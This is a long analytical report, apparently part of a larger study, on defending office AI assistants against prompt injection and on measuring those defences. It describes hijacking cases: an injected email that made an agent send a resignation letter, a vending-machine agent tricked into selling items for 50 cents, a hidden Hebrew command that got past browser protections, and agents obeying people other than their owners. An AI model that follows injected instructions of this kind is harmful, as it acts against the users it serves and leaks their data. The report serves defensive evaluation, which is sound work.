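Restricted access hides the reasoning from users but lets a few investigators open the full trace when they have a reason, and the system logs each time they do. This preserves the most evidence while exposing it to the fewest people. However, a trace may go unread until after the damage is done, unless an automated monitor checks it as the agent works. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't set up restricted access because these providers don't give them the raw trace.

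A reasonable compromise for Ruth's assistant would be to show her each action with a short summary of the reason and keep redacted traces for a few weeks under restricted access. A hospital portal should probably show patients no reasoning at all.

The conflict is much weaker before an agent is deployed. A safety team can fill a test mailbox with invented suppliers and account numbers and read every trace in full without exposing anyone's data.

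## Why the controls are run continuously, and how the cycle works

Suppose Calder's safety team attacks the assistant in a test mailbox for a week, fixes the flaws it finds and approves the assistant. Within another week, the provider has released a new model, another company has reworded the description of one of the tools, and Ruth has received 300 emails that nobody tested. Advocates of continuous security argue that Calder has to keep testing and monitoring, mostly by machine, because systems change after approval, a model's output varies from run to run, attackers adapt, and people can't check everything by hand.

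### Changes after approval

Many changes need only a new test when they happen. Calder writes its own system prompt, decides when to add a tool, and may be able to keep the same model version for months. It has much less control over the documents that the model reads. Anyone who writes to Ruth adds to them, so that part of the system changes all day.

An upgrade can also make an assistant less secure. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Google DeepMind's tests of its own models, those that followed instructions well were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because an injection is also an instruction.

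Occasionally the whole product changes. OpenAI decided to close Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, on 9 August 2026, less than a year after launch, and move the agent into the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). A company that had approved the browser would have had to assess the app separately.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

The best-known evidence that attackers can adapt comes from a January 2025 publication by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time.

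CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's bank, travel and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

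The model was much more resistant to older attacks than its predecessor, and the 11 percent was a fair measure of that improvement. However, it was a very poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

CAISI also measured how much results vary between runs. It chose five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80 percent.

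If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average probably reached only 80 percent because it mixed easy and hard cases. An action that the agent almost never takes remains unlikely even after 25 tries, and the success rate for one it nearly always takes can't rise much. Repeating an attack therefore helped, but using a better attack made a much bigger difference in these tests.

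Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. One success is a low bar with about 19,000 attempts per model, and some models were much harder to attack than others. But attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, so someone who breaks a well-defended model may be able to attack weaker ones with little extra effort.

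It is less clear how often criminals do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners rank injection as the top threat even though few incidents are on record. Most evidence for adaptive attacks comes from researchers and contestants, but the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI suggests outsiders will develop new methods when they have enough to gain.

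### What a clean test can prove

The formula that turns a 1 percent chance per attempt into about 63 percent over 100 independent attempts also shows how much Calder can learn from a test in which every attack fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, with 95 percent confidence:

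*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials with no success | Highest plausible rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A large company whose assistants read ten malicious documents a day could see no successful attacks in 300 trials and still suffer one every ten days in deployment.

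Both calculations assume independent attempts, but real attempts seldom are. Suppose one wording in every hundred always works on a model and the others never do, so the average success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1 percent chance of success, while one who sends 100 randomly chosen wordings once each has about a 63 percent chance. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better still. Repeating one email 300 times likewise shows testers only how the model handles that email.

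An adaptive attacker is a bigger problem for the second calculation, which applies only to attacks that resemble the ones in the test. The attacker can choose different ones. Google's results show that even a large sample can mislead. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. The sampling error on the 18 percent is only about 2 percentage points either way. But a new injection developed against Gemini 2.5 itself succeeded in 94.6 percent of trials in one scenario. The researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

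These sample sizes are also the best argument for automation. If Calder tests 40 attack scenarios 300 times each, it must run 12,000 trials. At two minutes a trial, a person would need 400 hours and would have to start again after the next change. Google's researchers found their first successful injections by hand but soon could not keep up with new models and the randomness of the results. Automation can handle the repetition, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios matter and what counts as harm.

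### The cycle at Calder

Calder begins with an inventory of everything that affects what the assistant reads or does: the model version, the system prompt, each tool and its description, the document sources, the permissions, and where traces and logs end up. Software can store a fingerprint of each tool description and raise an alarm if the description changes. RAND, an American research institute, recommends a central inventory and a review of every change for AI systems in use.

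The team uses the inventory to write a threat model, which states who might attack, what text they can control and what they want. One entry for the assistant might describe a stranger who can email Ruth, can't see her screen and wants suppliers' bank details. The threat model should also include leaks with no attacker, such as an account number in a trace that a support engineer can open.

The team then turns each entry into an automated test with a clear result. For the stranger, the test fails if the assistant calls the message tool with an invented account number and an outside address. For the engineer, the test searches the stored trace for that number. Calder runs a fixed set of these tests whenever anything in the inventory changes. It also runs an adaptive attacker before major changes and on a regular schedule, because new attacks appear even when Calder changes nothing.

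Before seeing the results, Calder sets a separate release threshold for each type of attack, because some attacks succeed more often or do more harm than others. In CAISI's tests, the agent often obeyed an instruction to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Attempts to steal the user's largest files succeeded less often, but such a theft would do far more harm than sending an innocuous email. Calder might allow no successes in 3,000 trials for the theft of bank details and a 2 percent success rate for a slightly distorted summary. It also needs a minimum score on ordinary tasks, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass every security test.

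A team under pressure can get around its own threshold by repeating a failed test until it passes. If the true rate of theft is 0.1 percent, a run of 3,000 trials will show no thefts about 5 percent of the time. Over 14 runs, the chance of at least one such result is just over 50 percent.

Once the assistant is live, monitoring looks for behaviour that the tests missed. Suppose that in June the message tool rejects an address that is in no supplier record, and the log shows that the assistant had just read an email from a stranger. To contain the incident, Calder first turns off the message tool for everybody, removes the email from all mailboxes so that no other assistant retrieves it, and replaces any password the assistant might have exposed. It also stops the scheduled deletion of the relevant traces. If the log shows that personal data got out, the company may have to notify people.

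Repair often takes longer. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google keeps its rules on links and combinations of tools in a central policy engine, so staff can block a new attack by changing a setting while others retrain the models. Such a block may stop only one wording of the attack. If the assistant could open every supplier's bank details when it needed only one supplier's payment date, Calder should remove that access as well.

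Finally, the team adds the attack to the fixed tests, so that a later change can't bring the weakness back unnoticed. Google reproduces each new attack, checks whether it is a duplicate and assigns it to someone. Because one copy of an attack is not enough, Google also generates variants, using some for training and holding others back for testing. It then attacks products such as Gmail with and without the new defence to measure the difference.

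### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again several times before settling on a final version.

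OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning and they can't. A stolen reasoning trace could therefore help someone improve an injection, as well as copy the model.

In one attack, the automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind and gave it to all Atlas users. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped.

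OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models, so that each side had to improve as the other did. In scenarios from an earlier contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human testers. Nasr and colleagues' human contestants had beaten an automated search, but their score was combined, and that search had far less training than GPT-Red. OpenAI still uses human testers and outside organisations.

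GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. The test scenarios were not part of the training, but the model had trained against the same attacker, and a different one might do better. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol at below 10 percent, which could still be far above 0.05 percent.

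In August 2026, two days before Atlas was due to close, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had got past the protections of Atlas and other AI browsers. Tests written only in English would have missed the command.

### Google's results on Gemini

Google's account is more useful for judging whether the cycle works, because it gives results for two generations of a model. Shi and colleagues used three automated attackers to try to make Gemini send out a passport number from an earlier conversation. The first writes many versions of an injection and develops the most promising, the second revises its injections using feedback from another model, and the third adds random tokens and keeps those that help. The table shows how often the best injection from each attacker succeeded.

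| Tool used for the theft | Attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Many versions | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Second model's advice | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Many versions | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Second model's advice | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that used the email tool but not the calendar. The training still helped against calendar attacks, though hardly at all against those from the strongest attacker. A deployer that adds a tool therefore can't assume that the model's resistance will extend to it.

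Adding a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, made a much larger difference in the calendar scenario. With the warning, the strongest attacker succeeded 10.8 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent on Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also stop an assistant from sharing information the user wants to share. Deep and colleagues' attacker eventually got past written rules, so the success rate might rise with more attempts.

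These tests covered only the model, not the other safeguards in Google's products. In an April 2026 update, Gavish says that attacks on Gemini have become less successful but gives no rates. Public information describes Google's cycle in some detail but doesn't show how well it has worked since 2025.

### Official categories and legal duties

The main lists of threats include prompt injection. It is first in OWASP's 2026 list, as it was in the two earlier editions. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists it as AML.T0051. The entry, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, covers direct and indirect injections as well as ones triggered by a later event. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that make an agent take harmful actions.

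OWASP's list has no separate category for trace leakage. The closest of the ten entries, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are "sensitive information disclosure", ranked second, and "hidden context exposure". Sensitive information disclosure includes an account number leaked through a trace. Hidden context exposure used to cover only leaks of the system prompt, but OWASP has broadened it to other hidden text, according to Akamai, an internet security company. It arguably now includes reasoning stolen from a provider.

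MITRE's closest entry to chain-of-thought leakage is "LLM Data Leakage". Its definition, which MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Data Leakage* repeats, describes an adversary who writes prompts to extract sensitive information. It doesn't mention reasoning or cover a model that copies a phone number into a log during an ordinary request. Promptfoo's *CoT PII Trace Leakage*, an entry in the testing company's database, treats the leak of personal data through reasoning as a separate problem. A team that builds its tests from lists without such an entry may never check its reasoning traces.

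The lists also change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research group, helped develop and update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS, so a threat model based on an old edition will have gaps.

The law requires monitoring after release only in some cases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Britain's version of it require organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where appropriate. They must also report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of them. These rules apply to an office assistant as much as to any other system. The EU's AI Act sets further monitoring duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, although in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties. An assistant that looks up invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

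The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to monitor their AI agents. In January, CAISI (2026) asked the public for advice on securing agents and named hijacking as a risk, but the request did not impose any requirements.

### Objections to constant monitoring

Critics worry that companies will settle for a monitoring service, which they can subscribe to in an afternoon, rather than remove an agent's unnecessary permissions, which may take weeks and annoy its users. In the talk *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed*, Lidzborski (2026) draws on three years of securing Gemini in Google's office software to argue that defenders can't win by filtering each new attack. He puts structural limits first, including fixed rules for what an agent may do. Yet the talk's companion page, *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, calls security a continuous feedback loop and recommends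 aggressive testing.

These positions are compatible because a good design reduces what Calder has to test. If the assistant can't contact outsiders, Calder doesn't need thousands of trials to see whether an email can make it do so. It only has to check that nobody has added a tool that would let it. But designs can also fail after release. EchoLeak bypassed a list of approved sites, and Panfilov and colleagues found the flaw in encrypted reasoning blocks when three large providers were already using them.

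The objection about logs is harder to answer. The same companion page advises developers to "log everything", but *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), a report by the security company Intrinsec, lists leaks through logs, transcripts and poor retention among the main risks to companies that use language models. Short retention periods and invented test data reduce this risk, but Calder may most want to delete the very details that explain a real attack.

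Critics also point out that many people who recommend continuous security sell it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced its latest list together with four new sponsors, including companies that sell AI security products. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, is a senior executive at Exabeam, a security company. However, the project checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents this time. Wilson advises assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and limiting what it can access and do, some of which requires no paid subscription. CAISI, which has no product to sell, also found that security tests have to keep changing.

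None of this shows that a particular product works. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of security in hosted language models and found that researchers had tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks. Before paying for a monitoring service, Calder should ask the vendor to test it against an adaptive attacker on a copy of Calder's assistant, and to count the false alarms on a week of ordinary email.

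## What has been measured in deployed enterprise systems

A trial on a copy of Calder's assistant would be more informative than any published figure, because it would use Calder's own tools, permissions and email. Most companies have only published figures to rely on, and few of these figures measure harm in a working system.

The most direct evidence would come from a live system where a control protects some users but not other, similar users. If the protected users suffered fewer thefts or leaks, the control would be the likely reason. Tests of complete products provide the next most direct evidence because they include the real tools and safeguards, although testers stage the attacks. Tests of a model in a simulated workplace leave out the deployer's permissions and filters. Incident reports describe real attacks but rarely include how many similar systems escaped harm, and surveys mostly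 record what people believe.

### Live systems

The big providers have published a little about live use. Anthropic's estimate of how much its measures have reduced distillation and OpenAI's counts of suspicious prompts in July 2026 both come from real traffic. However, both concern the theft of a provider's reasoning rather than a customer's data. Google tests new defences by attacking products such as Gmail with and without them, which is the right comparison, but its April 2026 update gave no rates.

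None of the three describes a trial that gave a control to a random share of customers and compared them with the rest. Software companies often release features to a random share of users first, so a company may have run such a trial without publishing the result.

### Complete products under staged attack

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's tests and risks, includes a test of Claude Cowork, a product that lets the model operate a web browser. Anthropic built 110 environments, each containing an attack that had worked against an older model in testing, and made ten attempts in each. With the injection safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64 percent) succeeded, across 10 environments. None succeeded with auto mode on, which combines a detector for injected instructions with the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

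The model and the attacks were the same in both runs, so the safeguards probably explain the difference. But Cowork always runs the detector, so no customer ever had the unprotected version, and the test doesn't show how much auto mode adds to the protection customers already had. Even with zero successes, a true success rate of up to 0.27 percent would be plausible if all 1,100 attempts were independent. Because ten attempts with the same attack are closer to a single trial, the test is closer to 110 trials, and zero successes in 110 trials can't rule out a rate of 2.7 percent.

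A new attack can matter more than either margin. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against auto mode in Claude Code, and every attack failed. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Rehberger, who had earlier altered Gemini's memory, then succeeded with a targeted attack in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of trials. The firm's figure can be correct for its 72 scenarios, but a buyer can infer very little from it about other attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

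### One attempt and two hundred

Fable 5.1's card also covers programming agents, where the attacker had many more attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 programming scenarios. It then ran Shade against Claude models in the same scenarios, with and without the detector, allowing 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows Anthropic's results for the newest and strongest version of Shade, with the models' reasoning switched on.

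| Model | Successful attempts, no detector | Successful attempts, with detector | Scenarios broken, no detector | Scenarios broken, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

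For Fable 5.1, the detector blocked more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it kept only two scenarios from being breached. It would help a lot if the deployer suspends accounts after a few failed attempts, but much less if attackers can keep trying.

Anthropic considers this a highly permissive test because real attackers can't practise on the exact task, and they risk detection each time they try. The card's injection results also don't include a false positive rate for the detector, so Calder couldn't work out how many harmless files the detector would flag.

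Another safeguard caused most of Fable 5.1's failures. When a classifier flags a request as related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. That happened to about 64 percent of the requests in this test, including every request in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, though these may have been easier to handle because the classifier had not flagged them. Still, a control against misuse by customers seems to have exposed those customers to injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

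Results were very different when agents operated a computer through its screen. Across 14 scenarios, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, with or without the detector. In February, according to VentureBeat, attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If the February test also used 14 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. The improvement since then is large if the attacks were about equally strong.

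Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 in November, and its system card also has a section on injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### OpenAI's and Google's figures

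OpenAI separates direct injections from indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded between 2.94 and 3.77 percent of the time on average, compared with about 0.05 percent for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99 percent for direct injection and 97.13 percent for indirect injection. The scores are the share of attacks that failed, so about 2.9 percent of indirect attacks succeeded.

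For an assistant that reads strangers' email, the indirect score matters far more. If each attempt had an independent 2.9 percent chance of success, an attacker would need about 24 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. TechRepublic rightly cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and are not the odds of a breach in production.

Google's most detailed account of its own tests is still Shi and colleagues' work on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The Gemini 4 figures here come from outside Google.

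### PromptArmor's test of office work

PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with one of the defences Wang and colleagues tested. The company's *FrontierBreach* measures how often attacks succeed against agents doing long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems.

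| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Attacks succeeded 34.9 percent of the time across the 21 models in the original test. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters a great deal for these attacks. A newer model isn't always safer, as the two Kimi models show.

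Smaller gaps between models are less certain. Every percentage is consistent with 210 results per model, and PromptArmor labels the test "k=5". If that means 42 tasks with five attempts at each, attempts at the same task would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all five always agreed, Fable 5.2's margin of error would be about 9 percentage points instead of 4.2, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 could be due to chance.

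PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells help with the risks of AI products, and it advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. A benchmark designed to break models is useful for finding weaknesses, but its average success rate depends on which attacks the designers kept. The results compare different models, not the same system with and without a control, so they don't show how much a filter or a permission limit would help.

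### Six results for one model

Both Anthropic and PromptArmor tested Claude Opus 5. The table puts their results together, using Anthropic's figures without injection-specific safeguards.

| Test | Attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Shade, operating a computer through its screen | 0.18% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's browser test | 2.1% |
| Shade, programming, older version | 2.7% |
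| FrontierBreach, k=5 | 10.0% |
| Shade, programming, newer version | 90.9% |

The highest rate is about 500 times the lowest, for the same model. The two programming results used the same 40 scenarios, and only the attacker had improved. So if one card reports 3 percent and another 10 percent, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests.

Tests with the same name also change. The Decoder, citing Opus 5's model card, reported a 2.0 percent attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8 percent for Opus 5. By then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and its results included answers from the fallback model. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs had used reasoning despite being labelled as having none.

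Opus 5's browser results also changed. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios and suggested in its headline that the model might have solved the problem. In Anthropic's September test of 110 environments, attacks succeeded in seven with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

Cards from different companies are even harder to compare because they measure different things. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and gave a score where higher is better. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered several kinds of product. For browser agents, it gave an attack success rate, where lower is better, of 31.5 percent per attempt without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them.

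Even Gray Swan's benchmark, which applies the same attacks to every company's models, doesn't test them under the same conditions. It tested Claude models without their injection safeguards and, as Anthropic understands it, tested the others through public services that may or may not have them. The attacks came from public contests, and models that took part tend to do worse because contestants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic left those models out of its comparison. Fable 5.1 then had an attack success rate of 1.0 percent after 15 attempts, compared with 9.2 percent for the best model from another company. That gap is probably real for these attacks, but the figures come from a card published by Anthropic, which sells Fable 5.1.

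Comparisons within a single card are more useful to a deployer. When a provider runs the same attacks on the same model with and without a safeguard, the difference in results measures the safeguard's effect in that test.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a similar method, drawn from a study of 14 models. The method uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time, whereas the models in most comparisons usually differ in several ways at once. Like FrontierBreach, though, the study tests models, so it does not show how much protection a deployer's own permissions and filters would add.

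### The review of 100 agents

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) reported in its headline that only 11 percent of AI agents "survive a single hostile document". The article described the second-quarter edition of the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which covered 100 commercial and publicly available agents, and relied on a summary by the news site Help Net Security.

AIRQ scored each agent on how many ways an attacker can reach it, how much damage it could do, and which defences it has. The 11 percent are the agents categorised as "Fortified Leaders", which have a large attack surface and strong defences. Tech Times describes no attack on any of the agents, so its article does not support the word "survive" in the headline. The article also does not explain whether the reviewers operated the agents or scored them from the makers' documentation.

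The other 89 agents didn't necessarily fail anything. An agent that reads no outside text and can't send messages would have a small attack surface, so it couldn't be a Fortified Leader no matter how safe it was. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' action-selector chatbot, which never receives the results of its actions, might well be excluded for this reason.

AIRQ rated programming agents and agents that operate a computer as the riskiest, because they read untrusted text and have broad access. Its scores could help a company decide which agents to examine first. But a defence score only predicts how well an agent is protected, and checking that prediction requires attacking the agent or monitoring it in use.

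### Attacks outside the laboratory

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use prompt injection against AI agents. This shows intent, but doesn't show that anyone has lost data to these attacks.

Other known cases aren't confirmed thefts either. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, the hidden comment for a GitHub bot was probably a rehearsal, and OpenAI's July count covers prompts, not stolen traces. The academics who hid instructions in their papers did target real reviewers, but their attempts don't show that any paper got a better review.

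According to Cross, IBM put the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million. An average implies that IBM counted at least some successful attacks, so these attacks are not purely hypothetical, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Some reports about injection include figures on a different problem, attacks in which AI is the attacker's tool. Tech Times cites an 89 percent yearly rise in "AI-enabled attacks" and an AI agent that broke into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. A company with no AI system of its own could suffer such an attack, and an injection filter wouldn't help.

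In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers put agents under pressure with impersonation, manipulation and injected text, and described eleven cases, including some in which an agent obeyed people who weren't its owner. The researchers point out that a single example is often enough to demonstrate a weakness. But because they looked for failures and wrote up the ones they found, their cases can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

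Surveys are even weaker evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 92 percent of security professionals were worried about the effects of AI agents, according to Tech Times. This is good evidence of concern, but not of whether any control works, because people with excellent controls may worry as much as people with none.

### Leakage through reasoning traces

The evidence on reasoning traces is thinner. Green and colleagues, Ahrend and colleagues, and Otroshi Shahreza all measured leaks using invented people, and Das and colleagues compared traces before and after training in the same kind of setting. None reports a leakage rate from live use, before or after the deployer added a control.

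Khan and K S came closest by comparing ordinary and filtered logs of the same real sessions with programming agents. They counted passwords and keys, but not the personal details of people such as Norvik's contact. Their filtered log also avoids leaks largely by storing much less.

OpenAI's before-and-after figures concern how often simulated attackers could extract hidden reasoning and not how much private data the reasoning contained.

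A deployer could produce the missing figures fairly easily by searching a sample of its traces for customers' account numbers before and after turning on redaction. It would have little reason to publish them, because the "before" figure would show that the company had been storing private data where it didn't belong, and customers or a regulator might ask how long it had been doing so.

### Why the published figures are hard to interpret

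Incident counts need to be considered relative to how much each system is used. Suppose one assistant has 10 reported thefts across 100,000 companies and another has 2 across 1,000. The second has fewer thefts, but its rate per company is 20 times as high. Even a rate per company may be too crude, because one company's assistant might read a hundred emails a day and another's a million.

Undisclosed and undetected incidents can reverse the apparent effect of a control. A company might suffer 20 thefts a year and notice only 4. If it then buys a product that halves thefts to 10 and improves its logs so that it notices 8, recorded thefts double even though actual thefts fall by half. Conversely, a product that made thefts harder to notice would lower the recorded number even if it prevented none.

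Vendor funding pushes results in different directions, because a model provider benefits from low attack success rates against its own model, while a company that sells protection benefits from high rates against everyone's. Either can get very different rates without fabricating data by changing the scenarios or the number of attempts, as the results for Opus 5 show. Vendors can also leave unfavorable tests unpublished. Outsiders can at least correct for a known interest when a vendor publishes its attacks, number of attempts and failures.

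Old tests also become uninformative as models improve. OpenAI said in July that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the results to distinguish them. A vendor could therefore add a useless filter to such a model and truthfully report that almost no attacks succeeded.

Even a company with complete records and no product to sell has trouble measuring a control's effect when other things change at the same time. If Calder adds a filter in the same month that its provider releases a stronger model, a fall in successful attacks could come from either change, or from attackers moving to easier targets. Two controls can also interfere with each other, as the hacking classifier and the older fallback model did in Anthropic's test.

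### A field study that could settle the question

Suppose a provider and several large customers want to know whether an email filter prevents theft from office assistants, and how much work it adds. They randomly assign the filter to half of 860 teams. They randomize by team rather than by employee because colleagues forward one another's email and search the same documents. All the teams keep their existing protections.

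The same study could test a second control, such as a rule that the assistant may message only known suppliers. The researchers would randomly assign equal numbers of teams to have both controls, only the filter, only the rule or neither. They could then see whether the filter adds anything when the rule is in place. Estimating how the two controls interact would take more teams than estimating either one's overall effect.

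Waiting for criminals to attack would take too long. If one unfiltered team in a thousand suffered a theft each year and the filter halved that rate, a one-year study would need about 47,000 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The researchers would therefore hire attackers, place invented supplier records in every team's files, and count a theft whenever one of those records reached a server they had set up. If the attackers succeeded against 10 percent of unfiltered teams and 5 percent of filtered ones, about 430 teams in each group would be enough.

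The attackers need a fixed budget for each team, for example 50 emails over three months and a set amount of computing. They should see only what an outsider could see, and be free to change their approach after each failure. The researchers should randomly assign each attacker to either filtered or unfiltered teams, so that tricks learned on one group don't carry over to the other. They would report the share of teams breached after 1, 10 and 50 emails, because a filter that only delayed the attackers would look good after one email and poor after 50.

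The provider could keep updating its model during the study, as long as every team received each update on the same day. An update might change the success rate in all groups, but it couldn't create a difference between groups unless it affected the filter. The researchers could check for that by comparing results before and after the update.

The researchers could also use the invented records to measure leaks through reasoning. They could redact the traces of half the teams, again chosen at random, and have a program search every team's stored traces and logs for the invented account numbers, so nobody would have to read a real supplier's details. They should also look for copies in places the redaction doesn't reach, such as a developer's dashboard.

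Reviewers who don't know the study's purpose could count false alarms by checking a random sample of the emails the filter blocked. Lost work is harder to measure, but the researchers could compare how long each group took over common tasks, how many tasks the assistant left unfinished and how often people gave up and did the job by hand. If a filter made each team lose ten minutes a week, 430 teams would lose about 72 hours a week. With 50 emails per team, it would have prevented about 21 planted thefts.

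Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often real attackers try, which tests with hired attackers can't show. The researchers should therefore also search all the teams' logs for real attempts and record them separately from the hired attackers' attempts. The results would still apply mainly to companies like those that took part, and companies that volunteer for a security study probably have better security than most.

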